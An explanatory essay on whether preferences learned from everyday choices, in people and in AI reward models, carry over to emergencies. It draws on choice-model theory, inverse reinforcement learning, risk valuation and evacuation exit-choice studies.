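# Do preferences learned from routine behaviour hold in emergencies and rare high-stakes situations?

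## Learning preferences from everyday choices

Economists, transport planners and software designers learn about people's preferences by watching ordinary choices, such as which route a driver takes, which brand a shopper buys or which of two answers a reader likes better. A preference is a person's ranking of options by how much she values them, and it may differ from what she chooses. The analyst fits a model to records of ordinary choices (routine data), then uses it to predict or make choices in another setting. This second step is called transfer, and it is safest when the two settings are similar. An emergency is a sudden situation with serious possible harm, little time and unfamiliar options, so it bears little resemblance to everyday settings. But direct observations of emergencies are rare, so people who plan for fires and storms, or build machines that may have to act in them,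 have a strong reason to use routine data.

A commuter leaves her station by the east exit every working day. One morning an alarm sounds while she is still on the platform. After several hundred mornings of observation, the east exit may well be the right guess for what she wants now, but she could have quite different reasons for using it. Perhaps it is closest to her office, which hardly matters in a fire. Perhaps she hates queues and the east exit rarely has one, so she might go west if the east exit were crowded. Or she may never have learned that there is a west exit.

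Her habit is evidence of a revealed preference, one inferred from what someone actually chose. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. A stated preference is what someone says she would choose in a described situation. Evacuation researchers use both. In *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized*, Haghani, Sarvi and colleagues (2016) showed pictures of an emergency in a Melbourne building to 169 people who had just left it, and asked which exit they would take. The team then staged mock evacuations with paid participants in a model of the same floor. The answers about the pictures are stated preferences, and the filmed movements are revealed ones, though only roughly, because nobody in the model building was in danger.

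Either kind of evidence is useful in an emergency only if the choices reflect fairly stable preferences. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists before the rise of behavioural economics in the 1980s broadly agreed that each person's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant details of the situation, and revealed in choice. Behavioural research has since found systematic violations of consistency and context-independence. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes a continuing debate about whether preferences exist before a choice reveals them or whether people construct them as they choose. If people construct them, the commuter may have no preference about fire exits until the alarm sounds.

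### The choice model

A choice model is a formula that gives the probability of each choice from the features of the options. The usual version first assigns each option a utility, a single number for how much the person values it, and computes that number as a weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, such as the distance to an exit, and each weight w says how much that feature counts. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is then

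P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(U_A − U_B)))

where m is a positive number. Equal utilities give a probability of one half. As A pulls ahead, the probability climbs towards one, and m sets how steeply it climbs. A higher m means less choice noise, which is the part of choice that the weights do not explain. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, works out the extremes. As m falls to zero, the utilities stop mattering and every option becomes equally likely. As m grows without limit, the person takes the better option every time.

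*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two accounts of where the noise comes from. Economists usually suppose that each option carries some extra utility that the person can see and the observer cannot. If these extra utilities follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, the formula above follows exactly. On this account, the commuter picks her best option every day, and her choices look random only to an observer who doesn't know, for example, that her shoes hurt. Some machine-learning work instead treats the noise as error, meaning that people sometimes fail to pick the option they value most.

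The unexplained part of the commuter's behaviour could be private information or error. Both accounts give the same probabilities for a single choice, so no amount of routine data on such choices will decide between them. An assistant acting on her behalf should defer to her when she does something odd if the unexplained part is private information, but might do better to correct her if it is error.

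### Noise that looks like a change of values

Suppose the commuter loses 0.05 units of utility for every metre she walks and 0.1 for every person queuing at an exit, and let m be 1. The east exit is 40 metres away and has ten people queuing. The west exit is 100 metres away and has no queue. Her utility is −3 for the east exit and −5 for the west, so she goes east with probability 88%. Now suppose that after an alarm, with the same distances and queue, only 73% of commuters like her go east.

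The noise may have doubled, so that m is 0.5, or people may now mind queues twice as much. Both explanations give 73%. Halving both weights while m stays at 1 also gives 73%, and no choice data could separate that case from the extra noise, because m and the weights enter the formula only as a product. *Nested logit* (2026) shows more generally that multiplying every scale (m in this formula) by a constant and dividing every weight by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts therefore tend to set m to 1 and estimate the weights, so the weights they report also reflect the noise. Bierlaire warns that the inability to estimate m separately "does not mean that it does not exist", and that this is particularly important to remember when applying the model in a specific context; transferring it to an emergency is one such application.

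The problem doesn't affect ratios of weights, because m cancels. The commuter will walk two extra metres to avoid one person in a queue (0.1 divided by 0.05), however noisy her choices are. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, makes the same point about money. A change of scale leaves every estimate of what people would pay the same, but a change in sensitivity to cost alone alters those estimates. A second comparison, with no queue at either exit, shows how an analyst could tell the two explanations apart.

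| | Goes east: queue at east exit | Goes east: no queues | Extra metres to avoid one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 88% | 95% | 2 |
| Noise doubles | 73% | 82% | 2 |
| Weight on queues doubles | 73% | 95% | 4 |

With enough varied choices from the new setting, researchers can tell whether people's preferences have changed or only how consistently they act on them. Health researchers, who ask patients to choose between treatments, call the confusion of the two the scale-taste confound, and *Guidance or Misdirection?* uses a model that estimates shifts in consistency separately from shifts in taste. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* likewise explains that people's answers can become more or less variable over the course of a questionnaire without their preferences necessarily changing. Real fires rarely provide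 enough varied choices to separate the two, and the commuter's everyday record has even less variety. If she always goes east and the station never changes, the record shows that she prefers east to west but very little about why.

### The same inference in AI systems

AI developers routinely use this formula to build reward models, programs that score an AI system's outputs so that the ones people prefer score higher. For a language model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The choice formula gives the probability that the first answer wins, with learned scores in place of utilities and m fixed at 1. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, classes this as a binary logit, the economists' name for the two-option model. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting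 towards answers whose scores are unreliable.

Reward models use the same formula and have the same limits. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and Rawat adds that they do so only for the range of comparisons that the data cover. Unlike the commuter's record, a reward model usually combines judgements from many raters into one score. The trade-offs in that score depend on who the raters were and how the developers sampled them, and may not match those of any single user.

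Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour by searching for a reward function, a rule that scores each step, that would explain that behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the best-known large application, used people's recorded trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety, scenery and other features. Its worldwide driving model picked the driver's exact route about 50% of the time, against 43% for the better of two hand-designed scoring rules. That is a solid gain, but it leaves about half of all trips at least partly unexplained. The developers also removed trips that contained loops. This is sensible for everyday directions, but it may well exclude trips in which a driver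 turned back from a flooded road.

When behaviour unfolds over several steps, each choice depends on what the person expects to happen next. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone cannot separate what people want from what they expect. The commuter may take the stairs because she dislikes escalators or because she thinks the escalator is slower. Analysts commonly resolve this ambiguity by assuming that people's beliefs match the true odds. That assumption seems fair for someone who has climbed the same stairs hundreds of times, but it is much stronger when applied to how fast smoke will fill them. When the goal is obvious, analysts can use choices to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who treated winning the game as the known reward and inferred the servers' beliefs about where to aim.

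Even once the person's beliefs are settled, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which fits perfectly but generally differs from her true reward. More generally, an analyst can move reward between a step and the place where that step leads without changing the predicted behaviour. The resulting reward functions predict the same behaviour as long as actions have the consequences they had in the data, but their predictions can differ once those consequences change, as in a fire, when the stairs that led to the street yesterday may lead into smoke.

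Rawat and Rust recount an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method that copied expert behaviour, but it could develop a new crawling gait with a method built to extract a reward that carries over to new conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can fix its rewards up to a constant, so even a little evidence from outside the routine may be very useful.

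Personal agents, programs that send messages, book travel and spend money through a user's accounts, apply these methods to one person's decisions. Such an agent might rely on a general reward model, the user's own history, or some mixture. On most days, a wrong guess about what the user wants has a minor consequence, such as a returned parcel. If a storm is coming and the user is unreachable, the agent might have to make the same kind of guess about whether to buy the last seat out.

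### What an emergency changes

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now meets. Transport researchers have their own version of the worry. Russo and Chilà (2011), in *A Statistical Approach To Analyze User Behaviour In Road Evacuation*, say flatly that nobody can directly apply travel-demand models calibrated in ordinary conditions to an evacuation. For the commuter, the alarm can change any of the following:

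- The options. Staff may have closed the east exit, and a service door that she has never used may stand open.
- Her beliefs about danger. She will act one way if she takes the alarm for a drill and another if she smells smoke.
- The size of the stakes. A bad choice on an ordinary morning costs her a few minutes, and her record holds no weight for the risk of death because that feature never varied in it.
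- Her bodily state. Acute stress, a short bodily and mental response to a threat that researchers often measure by the hormone cortisol, might alter her weights, her noise, both or neither.
- Time. With seconds to decide, she may consider only the first exit she sees.
- The people nearby. A crowd is normally just a queue. In an alarm it may be a sign that others know the way out, or it may include someone who needs help, so the weight on other people could even change sign.

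A commuter may do something unexpected in an emergency because her options, her beliefs or the weights she gives to different outcomes have changed. Only a change in weights is a change in what she values. If the east exit is shut, she will leave by another even though her weights are the same. A modeller can handle that case by giving the old model the new list of exits, and can handle a changed belief in much the same way if somebody knows what she now believes. A changed weight is harder to handle because the routine data will not reveal the new one. An observer who sees only the unexpected action cannot tell which kind of change caused it.

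### What it means for a preference to "hold"

In the weakest sense, the commuter's preferences hold if the model still predicts her choice. An engineer deciding how wide to make the east exit may need nothing more. But the prediction can be right by luck. The model may predict that she will go east during the alarm because that exit is close to her office, when she actually goes east because everyone else does. If the crowd went another way, she would follow it and the prediction would be wrong.

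A stricter test is whether the weights stay the same in an emergency. If they do, the model can be applied to new exits and dangers, as long as they can be described using features it already has. But stable weights don't guarantee good predictions. A person may dislike walking and queuing exactly as much as before and still act in ways the model doesn't predict, because she is confused or wrongly believes that the east stairs are on fire. An analyst who saw only the failed prediction might report that her values had changed.

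The remaining sense concerns whether she would endorse the action. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They name five factors that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing and intertemporal choice (trading off the present against the future). Passive choice describes the commuter's mornings fairly well, and almost anyone in their first fire has limited personal experience. She could walk east out of habit, as the model predicted and with her weights unchanged, and think afterwards that it was stupid. An agent that steered her east would have matched her behaviour and her weights but served her badly. She might also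 endorse something that her mornings gave no hint of, such as going back down to the platform for a stranger.

Endorsement is the sense that matters most for a system acting in her place and the hardest to check, because her answer may depend on when someone asks. She might say one thing at home the night before, another on the platform, and something else a week later, when she knows how the fire turned out.

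## Estimating large, rare stakes from small, common ones

Even if a person's weights stay the same in an emergency, years of routine data may not be enough to estimate them. Some of what matters most in a fire never varies on an ordinary day, and the rest varies too little or too rarely to be much help.

### A danger that is always zero

Suppose that in a choice model with m set to 1, each minute of walking lowers the commuter's utility by 0.1 units and each unit of danger lowers it by c. Danger is zero on every route in her routine data, so the model always multiplies c by zero. As a result, c = 0 and c = 5 fit the data equally well, and another thousand such mornings would not help distinguish them.

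One morning there is smoke in the station. Route A takes 5 minutes and has danger 1, while route B takes 8 minutes and has danger 0. The utility of A is −0.5 − c and that of B is −0.8. The model predicts that she will take route A 57% of the time if c = 0 and about 1% of the time if c = 5.

The problem is easy to miss because software usually reports a value for c anyway. Machine-learning methods often penalise large weights, and this penalty makes zero the best value for any weight that never affects the fit. A model fitted this way would treat the smoky corridor only as a three-minute saving. The analyst has to get c from somewhere else, such as a survey, other people's behaviour or common sense.

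Economists use people's choices between safer and riskier cars and jobs to estimate how much those people value safety. It is hard to extend these estimates from small everyday risks to large, rare ones.

### Paying to remove a small risk and a large one

Economists usually express the result as the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which someone trades money for a small change in her chance of dying. Let p be her chance of dying this year, u the utility of her wealth if she lives, and v the utility of leaving that wealth behind if she dies. Her expected utility is (1 − p)u + pv. A small cut in the risk, dp, raises it by (u − v)dp. Paying an amount dw lowers it by ((1 − p)u′ + pv′)dw, where u′ and v′ are the utility of one more dollar in life and in death. At the most she would pay, the gain equals the loss, so

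dw/dp = (u − v) / ((1 − p)u′ + pv′)

If a person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is about $10 million. This formula gives a slope at one point, so it does not imply that she would pay $1 million to remove a 1 in 10 risk. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, stress that the standard approach applies only to small changes in risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, give the example of a community near a toxic waste dump. A thousand people who each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk will together pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but Pratt and Zeckhauser observe that a typical individual facing the whole one-tenth risk alone would hardly spend $1 million to remove it.

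She may not have $1 million, and even if she does, each dollar she gives up matters more to her than the one before. For example, two women might each have $500,000 and not care what happens to their money after they die (v = 0). One has utility u = 20 + ln(w/500,000), where w is her wealth. The other has u = 21 − 500,000/w, so her utility falls faster than the first woman's as she gets poorer. At their current wealth, both have a utility of 20 and value an extra dollar equally. The table gives the most that each would pay to remove a risk entirely.

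| Risk removed | $1,000 scaled up | Utility falls slowly | Utility falls faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $999 | $998 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,901 | $9,804 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $90,635 | $83,333 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $432,332 | $333,333 |

The two women differ by a dollar for the smallest risk, which is too little for any survey or wage record to detect, and by almost $100,000 for the largest. Scaling up from small risks would give the right answer for someone with $10 million whose utility rose linearly with her wealth, but not for either of them.

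Pratt and Zeckhauser call this reduction in large payments the high-payment effect. They also describe an opposing "dead-anyway" effect. When someone is already likely to die, she probably would not have lived to enjoy the money she spends on safety, so she is willing to spend more. In the formula, a higher p shifts the denominator from u′ towards the smaller v′. The woman whose utility falls slowly would pay about $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk when she is otherwise safe, about $2,000 when her chance of dying is 50%, and about $9,900 when it is 90%. To reduce that chance from 90% to 80%, she would give up all but $23 of her $500,000.

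Which effect is larger depends on the person's utilities, how high the risk was to begin with and how much of it she can remove. Emergencies often combine a high starting risk with a large possible reduction, so an analyst who scales up from routine data may not know whether the estimate is too high or too low. The dead-anyway effect also assumes that money is worth less to her after death. A parent with young children and no life insurance might value money more after her death, and would then pay less for safety as death became more likely. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no markets for annuities and life insurance.

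Her wealth does not, however, limit the payment she can demand for accepting a risk. In the simplest case that Hammitt and Treich consider, utility is proportional to wealth and money has no value to her after death. A person who faces no other risk of death would then want a ninth of her wealth to accept a 1 in 10 chance of dying. She would want nine times her wealth to accept a 9 in 10 chance, and no sum would persuade her to accept certain death.

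All of this assumes that people are consistent, which they may not be. In Russian roulette, the dead-anyway effect implies that a player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that people think the opposite, probably because removing the last bullet makes survival certain.

The small-risk figures may themselves be poor. In *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) cite a review of 405 survey estimates, fewer than 20% of which showed any sensitivity to the size of the risk reduction. Respondents may not grasp a risk of 1 in 100,000. The researchers propose asking about risks of several per cent, which people understand better, and then correcting for wealth and starting risk to obtain the small-risk value. They have so far tried this only on simulated answers, but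 starting from large risks still seems sensible for emergencies.

### Rabin's theorem

The same difficulty arises with bets over money. In expected-utility theory, a person judges a bet by averaging the utility of her final wealth over the possible outcomes, and she avoids risk only because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin proved that under this theory, even slight caution about modest bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

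Suppose someone would turn down, at any level of wealth, a coin flip that would win her $110 or lose her $100. Let r be the utility of her last $100. Her refusal means that the next $110 is worth at most r to her. Because she would also refuse when richer, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, so no gain is worth more than 11r. Losing $200 lowers her utility by at least 2r, losing the next $200 by at least 2.2r, and losing each further $200 by at least a tenth more than the one before. Losing $1,000 therefore lowers her utility by at least 12.2r, which is more than any gain could raise it, so she must refuse a coin flip that would lose her $1,000 or win her $1 billion.

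Almost nobody is like that, but an analyst who fitted a standard utility curve to a few small refusals could easily end up predicting that someone is. This mistake attributes all of her everyday caution to the curvature of her utility, whereas multiplying $1,000 by a thousand ignores that curvature.

The theorem is sound, so critics question what it applies to. It assumes she would refuse the small bet over a very wide range of wealth, which is a lot to infer from one refusal on one day. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes another reply, by Cox and Sadiraj, who argued that the problem affects only expected utility defined over wealth. If the person instead judges each bet by the income it brings, her refusals at different levels of wealth all give the same information about how she weighs a gain of $110 against a loss of $100. The absurd conclusion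 no longer follows, but neither does any other conclusion about $1,000, so this reply is little help to a forecaster.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, offers a more useful solution. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will refuse the small bet and still accept a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning $2,500. But changing theories doesn't always solve the problem. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

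*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022) provides direct evidence that attitudes to risk depend on the size of the stakes. Participants in its experiment said what they would pay for various lotteries. Changing the stakes while holding the odds fixed altered how cautious they were and could even turn caution into risk-seeking. A single measure of risk aversion estimated from small bets may therefore have the wrong sign for large ones.

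### Outcomes that people rarely see

People who learn odds from experience tend to act as if rare outcomes were even rarer than they are. Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig and colleagues (2004) reported this tendency, which psychologists call underweighting. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested 110 people, each on one of four tasks. Participants chose between the same two options 100 times without being told the odds. After each choice, they saw their result and what the other option would have given them. More points gave them a better chance of a 50p bonus.

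Two of the tasks involved rare events. In each, one option always paid zero and the other was risky. The table shows how often people, and the language models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested alongside them, chose the risky option.

| Risky option | Average payoff | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 nine times in ten, otherwise −10 | −0.1 | 71% | 74–90% |
| −1 nine times in ten, otherwise +10 | +0.1 | 28% | 14–49% |

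People mostly took the bet with the rare disaster and avoided the one with the rare prize, although both choices lost them points on average. With m = 1 and the true odds, the choice formula predicts 48% for the first bet and 52% for the second. If the rare outcome is given no weight, the formula predicts 71% and 29%, almost exactly what people did. The match is this close partly by luck, since m need not be 1. Still, an analyst who assumed these people were using the true odds would conclude that they hardly minded losing ten points, when they presumably did mind but chose as if the loss would not happen.

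A typical participant saw the rare outcome about ten times, so ignorance of it explains little here. People have far less experience of real hazards. If an exit becomes dangerous one morning in a thousand, a commuter who has used it on 300 mornings has a 74% chance of never having seen it dangerous.

The bias tends to reverse when people read the odds instead of learning them from experience. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of one-off choices between described gambles, people give rare events too much weight. People mostly learn everyday behaviour from experience, whereas an official warning describes the risk. Someone who ignored a hazard for years and then fled at the first warning might seem to have changed her mind about danger, when she had only received the odds in a different form.

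The time since a rare event also affects people's choices. In both tasks, people reacted least to the rare outcome three rounds after it happened, then grew more sensitive to it again. A surprise also made them more likely to switch, even to the option that had just gone wrong. Of those who had played safe, 58% moved to the risky option after seeing it lose ten points, compared with 48% after seeing it win one. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this change in sensitivity to people searching for patterns that aren't there. Routine data collected just after a scare could therefore differ from data collected a few weeks later, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

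The language models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024, so current models may well behave differently. They underweighted rare events for a different reason than people did. They mostly picked whatever had paid best in the previous round. That rule matched 78–91% of their choices, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 67% of people's. The models showed no wave and no tendency to switch after a surprise. A planner who used them to predict the public's choices might estimate the average roughly correctly but badly misjudge how people react to a recent disaster.

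### When behaviour identifies a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problems, and the analyst must also decide which outcome or action carries the reward. Suppose the commuter can take the stairs to the street or wait on the platform, and waiting is worth zero. One analyst assigns a reward of 3 to reaching the street, and another assigns it to climbing the stairs. With m = 1, both predict that she takes the stairs 95% of the time. If the gate at the top is locked and she knows it, the first analyst's prediction falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 95%.

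Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every situation, which lets them calculate the rewards for the others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, who assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing further from the story. That seems fair for a novel, but it is much harder to name an action with a known value in a burning building, where even standing still gets worse by the minute. Rawat and Rust warn that assuming the wrong value can lead to wrong forecasts for new conditions.

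The ambiguity doesn't affect every prediction. If every action still leads where it used to, and the only change is a known penalty added to one of them, all the reward functions that fit the old behaviour give the same forecast. But a fire usually changes where actions lead. The analyst then needs behaviour from other environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Rolland and colleagues that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee correct predictions in a new one, even when the reward remains partly ambiguous.

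Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its choices either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and that it has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. The system then meets patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed value by another drug. It could hold either of two sets of beliefs that agree on everything seen so far. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%; under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Because the two sets favour different treatments, the observer cannot tell which one the system will choose.

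That blood-pressure value was common, since 40% of the ordinary patients had it. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action in a new situation. Roughly, this is easier when the new condition was common in the old data, so it is harder for emergencies, which are rare. The theorem concerns AI systems, but the reasoning should apply to any decision-maker who acts on a picture of how the world works, including the commuter.

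All these results assume the analyst has the right account of how people turn goals into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this account will always be somewhat wrong. Most methods assume people choose nearly optimally, with some noise. But real people discount the future unevenly and respond to risk in ways these methods don't model. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred rewards when the account was wrong, and smaller errors as it improved. Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options a person has can sometimes be catastrophic. An analyst would make that mistake by assuming the commuter knew about the west exit.

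A good fit is little reassurance that the estimated reward is the one people actually have. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a method that assumes the wrong model of how people choose still produces a well-defined reward, which may differ from theirs.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that the obvious remedy, learning people's goals and their irrationality together from the same behaviour, allows degenerate answers even if the learner prefers simple explanations. The commuter's record would look the same if she wanted exactly what she gets, wanted the opposite and failed every time, or wanted nothing and walked east out of habit. Ruling out the absurd explanations requires an assumption about people that cannot be learned from the record.

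Even the more realistic accounts have mostly treated a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and tries to infer the goals of someone who is still learning how to reach them. That situation is closer to an emergency. The commuter knows her station well, but in her first fire she would be learning as she went, so a method that assumes settled habits could infer the wrong goals even from a complete recording of her actions.

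## Choosing an exit in normal and emergency conditions

*Human exit choice in crowded built environments* (Haghani and Sarvi, 2016) comes closest to directly testing whether everyday weights hold in an emergency. Interviewers asked passengers leaving a major railway station in Melbourne which exit they would have taken in various hypothetical situations there. Haghani and Sarvi fitted one choice model to the answers about normal conditions and another to the answers about an emergency.

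The features were the distance to each exit, the crowding around it, whether the passenger could see it, how near it was to her destination, how many other people were heading for it, and how the exits were spread around the station. The researchers used an error-component mixed logit, an extension of the choice formula that lets weights differ from person to person and lets similar exits share some of their unexplained appeal. Under the plain formula, a new door beside the east exit would draw the same fraction of users from the east and west exits, although most of its users would probably come from the east exit.

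In normal conditions, the exit's distance from the passenger's destination mattered most, though other features also affected the choice. In an emergency, passengers cared much more about avoiding crowded exits. The number of people heading for an exit had no significant effect on normal choices, but in an emergency it made most passengers less likely to choose that exit. Passengers' responses to it varied widely, and the effect depended on whether they could see the exit.

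If passengers act as they say they would, a planner who used the normal model to predict behaviour in a fire would overestimate how many would use the exits nearest their offices and underestimate how far they would go to avoid a queue. But passengers gave both sets of answers just after leaving a station where there was no emergency, so the study compares how people imagine an emergency with how they imagine an ordinary day.

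### Telling changed weights from changed noise

A change in noise alone would not alter the ratios of the weights, so the higher priority on avoiding crowds is evidence that the weights themselves changed. The result for people heading towards an exit is weaker evidence, because less noise in the emergency answers would increase every estimated weight, and an effect too small to detect in normal conditions might become detectable.

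Researchers can test this formally by fitting three models:

1. Fit one model to the normal choices and record its log-likelihood, L_N. This is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the choices people actually made, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.
2. Fit another model to the emergency choices and record L_E.
3. Fit a joint model to all the choices, with the same weights in both conditions but with the noise free to differ. Record L_J.

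Then compute

D = 2(L_N + L_E − L_J)

If only the noise changed, the joint model should fit almost as well as the two separate ones, and D should be small. With K weights, the separate models have 2K numbers to estimate and the joint model has K + 1, so statisticians compare D with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With five weights, D would exceed 9.5 by chance alone about one time in twenty.

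A large D shows that people's trade-offs changed, but not which weight changed or how much the noise did. To find out, an analyst must assume that at least one weight stayed the same. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite Hess and Rose's warning that even models designed to estimate differences in both weights and noise may fail to separate them. Haghani and Sarvi's separate models for the station can show a shift in priorities, but on their own they cannot show whether people would also choose more or less consistently in an emergency.

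### Pictures against mock evacuations

Haghani and colleagues published enough figures to run this test on their study, which compared choices made from pictures with behaviour in mock evacuations to see whether people move as they say they would. Both halves of the study concern emergencies, so it cannot show how choices in emergencies differ from those on ordinary days.

The people interviewed each saw 14 pictures and together made 2,338 usable choices among four exits. For the mock evacuations, the team recruited 150 other people and ran 20 trials in a simplified, scaled-down model of the building, with 75 or 150 of them at a time. Participants had to get out as fast as they could, as if running from an acute threat, while staff urged them on. An overhead camera tracked their coloured hats, and eleven coders then identified the moment when each person settled on an exit, recording 3,015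 choices.

Every effect had the same direction in both settings. People preferred exits that were closer, less congested and visible. They avoided a visible exit if others were heading for it, but were more likely to choose a hidden exit if others were heading there. But the trade-offs between these features were quite different in the two settings. The table gives ratios of the estimated weights.

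| Trade-off | Pictures | Mock evacuations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra metres to avoid one person waiting at an exit | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Extra metres to use a visible exit | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Extra people waiting that a visible exit makes up for | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| People heading for a hidden exit whose pull equals the deterrent of one person waiting | 7.6 | 1.5 |

Haghani and colleagues suggest that people looking at pictures underestimated distance because they didn't have to walk it. The scaled-down building could also explain some of the difference, since a metre in it may not be equivalent to a metre in the real one. *Comparing the route-choice behavior of pedestrians around obstacles in a virtual experiment* (2019) gives a similar warning about its own virtual and field data. But the last two rows also changed, and they don't involve distance. In the mock evacuations, people relied much more on others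 to find exits they could not see.

The formal test also suggests that the weights changed. The separate models have log-likelihoods of −2,855 for the pictures and −2,864 for the mock evacuations, or −5,719 together. Haghani and colleagues' joint model reached only −5,799, even though it let weights vary from person to person. A joint model with the same weights for everyone could not fit better, so D is at least 160, against a threshold of 9.5. The test treats repeated choices by the same person as independent, which exaggerates D, but probably not by enough to bring it below the threshold.

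In the joint model, choices were about twice as noisy in the mock evacuations as in the pictures. The researchers suggest that people in a moving crowd have less time to think and misjudge what they see. This explanation is plausible, but the estimate depends on which weights stayed the same. Choices in the mock evacuations were slightly less noisy than those in the pictures if distance mattered equally in both settings, but about three times noisier if congestion did.

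Even so, the two models made fairly similar predictions. When applied to the situations in the mock evacuations, their probabilities for each exit differed by 9.7 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.84. Haghani and colleagues conclude that they could have made broadly the same predictions from the pictures alone. This may be good enough for a rough forecast of where a crowd will go. But with four exits the average probability is only 25%, so an average gap of almost ten points is not small, and about 15% of the gaps exceeded 19 points. The comparison also doesn't show how often the picture model predicted the exit that people actually took, because it only compares the two models' predictions.

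### What a weight on crowding measures

Even a well-estimated weight on crowding may not be a preference about crowds. Suppose the commuter cares only about getting out quickly, and each second costs her *a* units of utility. She walks at speed *v*, and she expects each person ahead of her to add *s* seconds. For an exit at distance *d* with *n* people waiting,

U = −a(d/v + sn)

The weight on distance is then *a*/*v* and the weight on each person is *a* × *s*. She will walk *s* × *v* extra metres to avoid one person, however much she values time.

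If she walks at 1.25 metres a second and expects each person to take 1.6 seconds to get through the door, she will go the two extra metres assumed in the opening section. If she expects people to jam the door in a fire and take 3.2 seconds each, she will go four. She will also go four if she still expects 1.6 seconds but runs twice as fast. An analyst who saw either change might conclude that her dislike of crowds had doubled, even though her only aim in each case was to get out quickly.

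Researchers could separate beliefs about delay from other reasons for avoiding a crowded exit by varying how fast the queue moves while keeping its length fixed. If the number of people stopped mattering once the model included the expected wait, its original weight would have reflected a belief about delay. Any remaining effect might reflect a dislike of crowds or a fear of being crushed. Haghani and colleagues used doors 50 and 100 centimetres wide in their mock evacuations, but their models have no term for width.

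Their results on hidden exits suggest that people's choices depend heavily on their beliefs. People avoided others heading for a visible exit, who meant a longer queue, but tended to follow those heading for a hidden one, who may have known the way out. Someone who just disliked being near other people would have avoided the crowd in both cases. Haghani and Sarvi (2016) reached a similar conclusion from another set of hypothetical choices in *Pedestrian crowd tactical‐level decision making during emergency evacuations*. Most people treated others as a source of congestion and delay unless something about the escape was uncertain.

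In *‘Herding’ in direction choice-making during collective escape of crowds*, Haghani and Sarvi (2019) found that people in a simulated escape tended to avoid the direction that most others had chosen. Many evacuation models assume instead that frightened people follow the majority. The experiment involved 117 people on a basketball court. The two directions were physically identical, so the main difference between them was how many others had gone each way. To create urgency, Haghani and Sarvi split participants into two teams and offered a cash prize for fast escapes. Larger majorities put participants off more, and urgency didn't reverse this tendency and sometimes strengthened it. But a cash prize creates a different kind of urgency from smoke, and these participants had little doubt about where each direction led.

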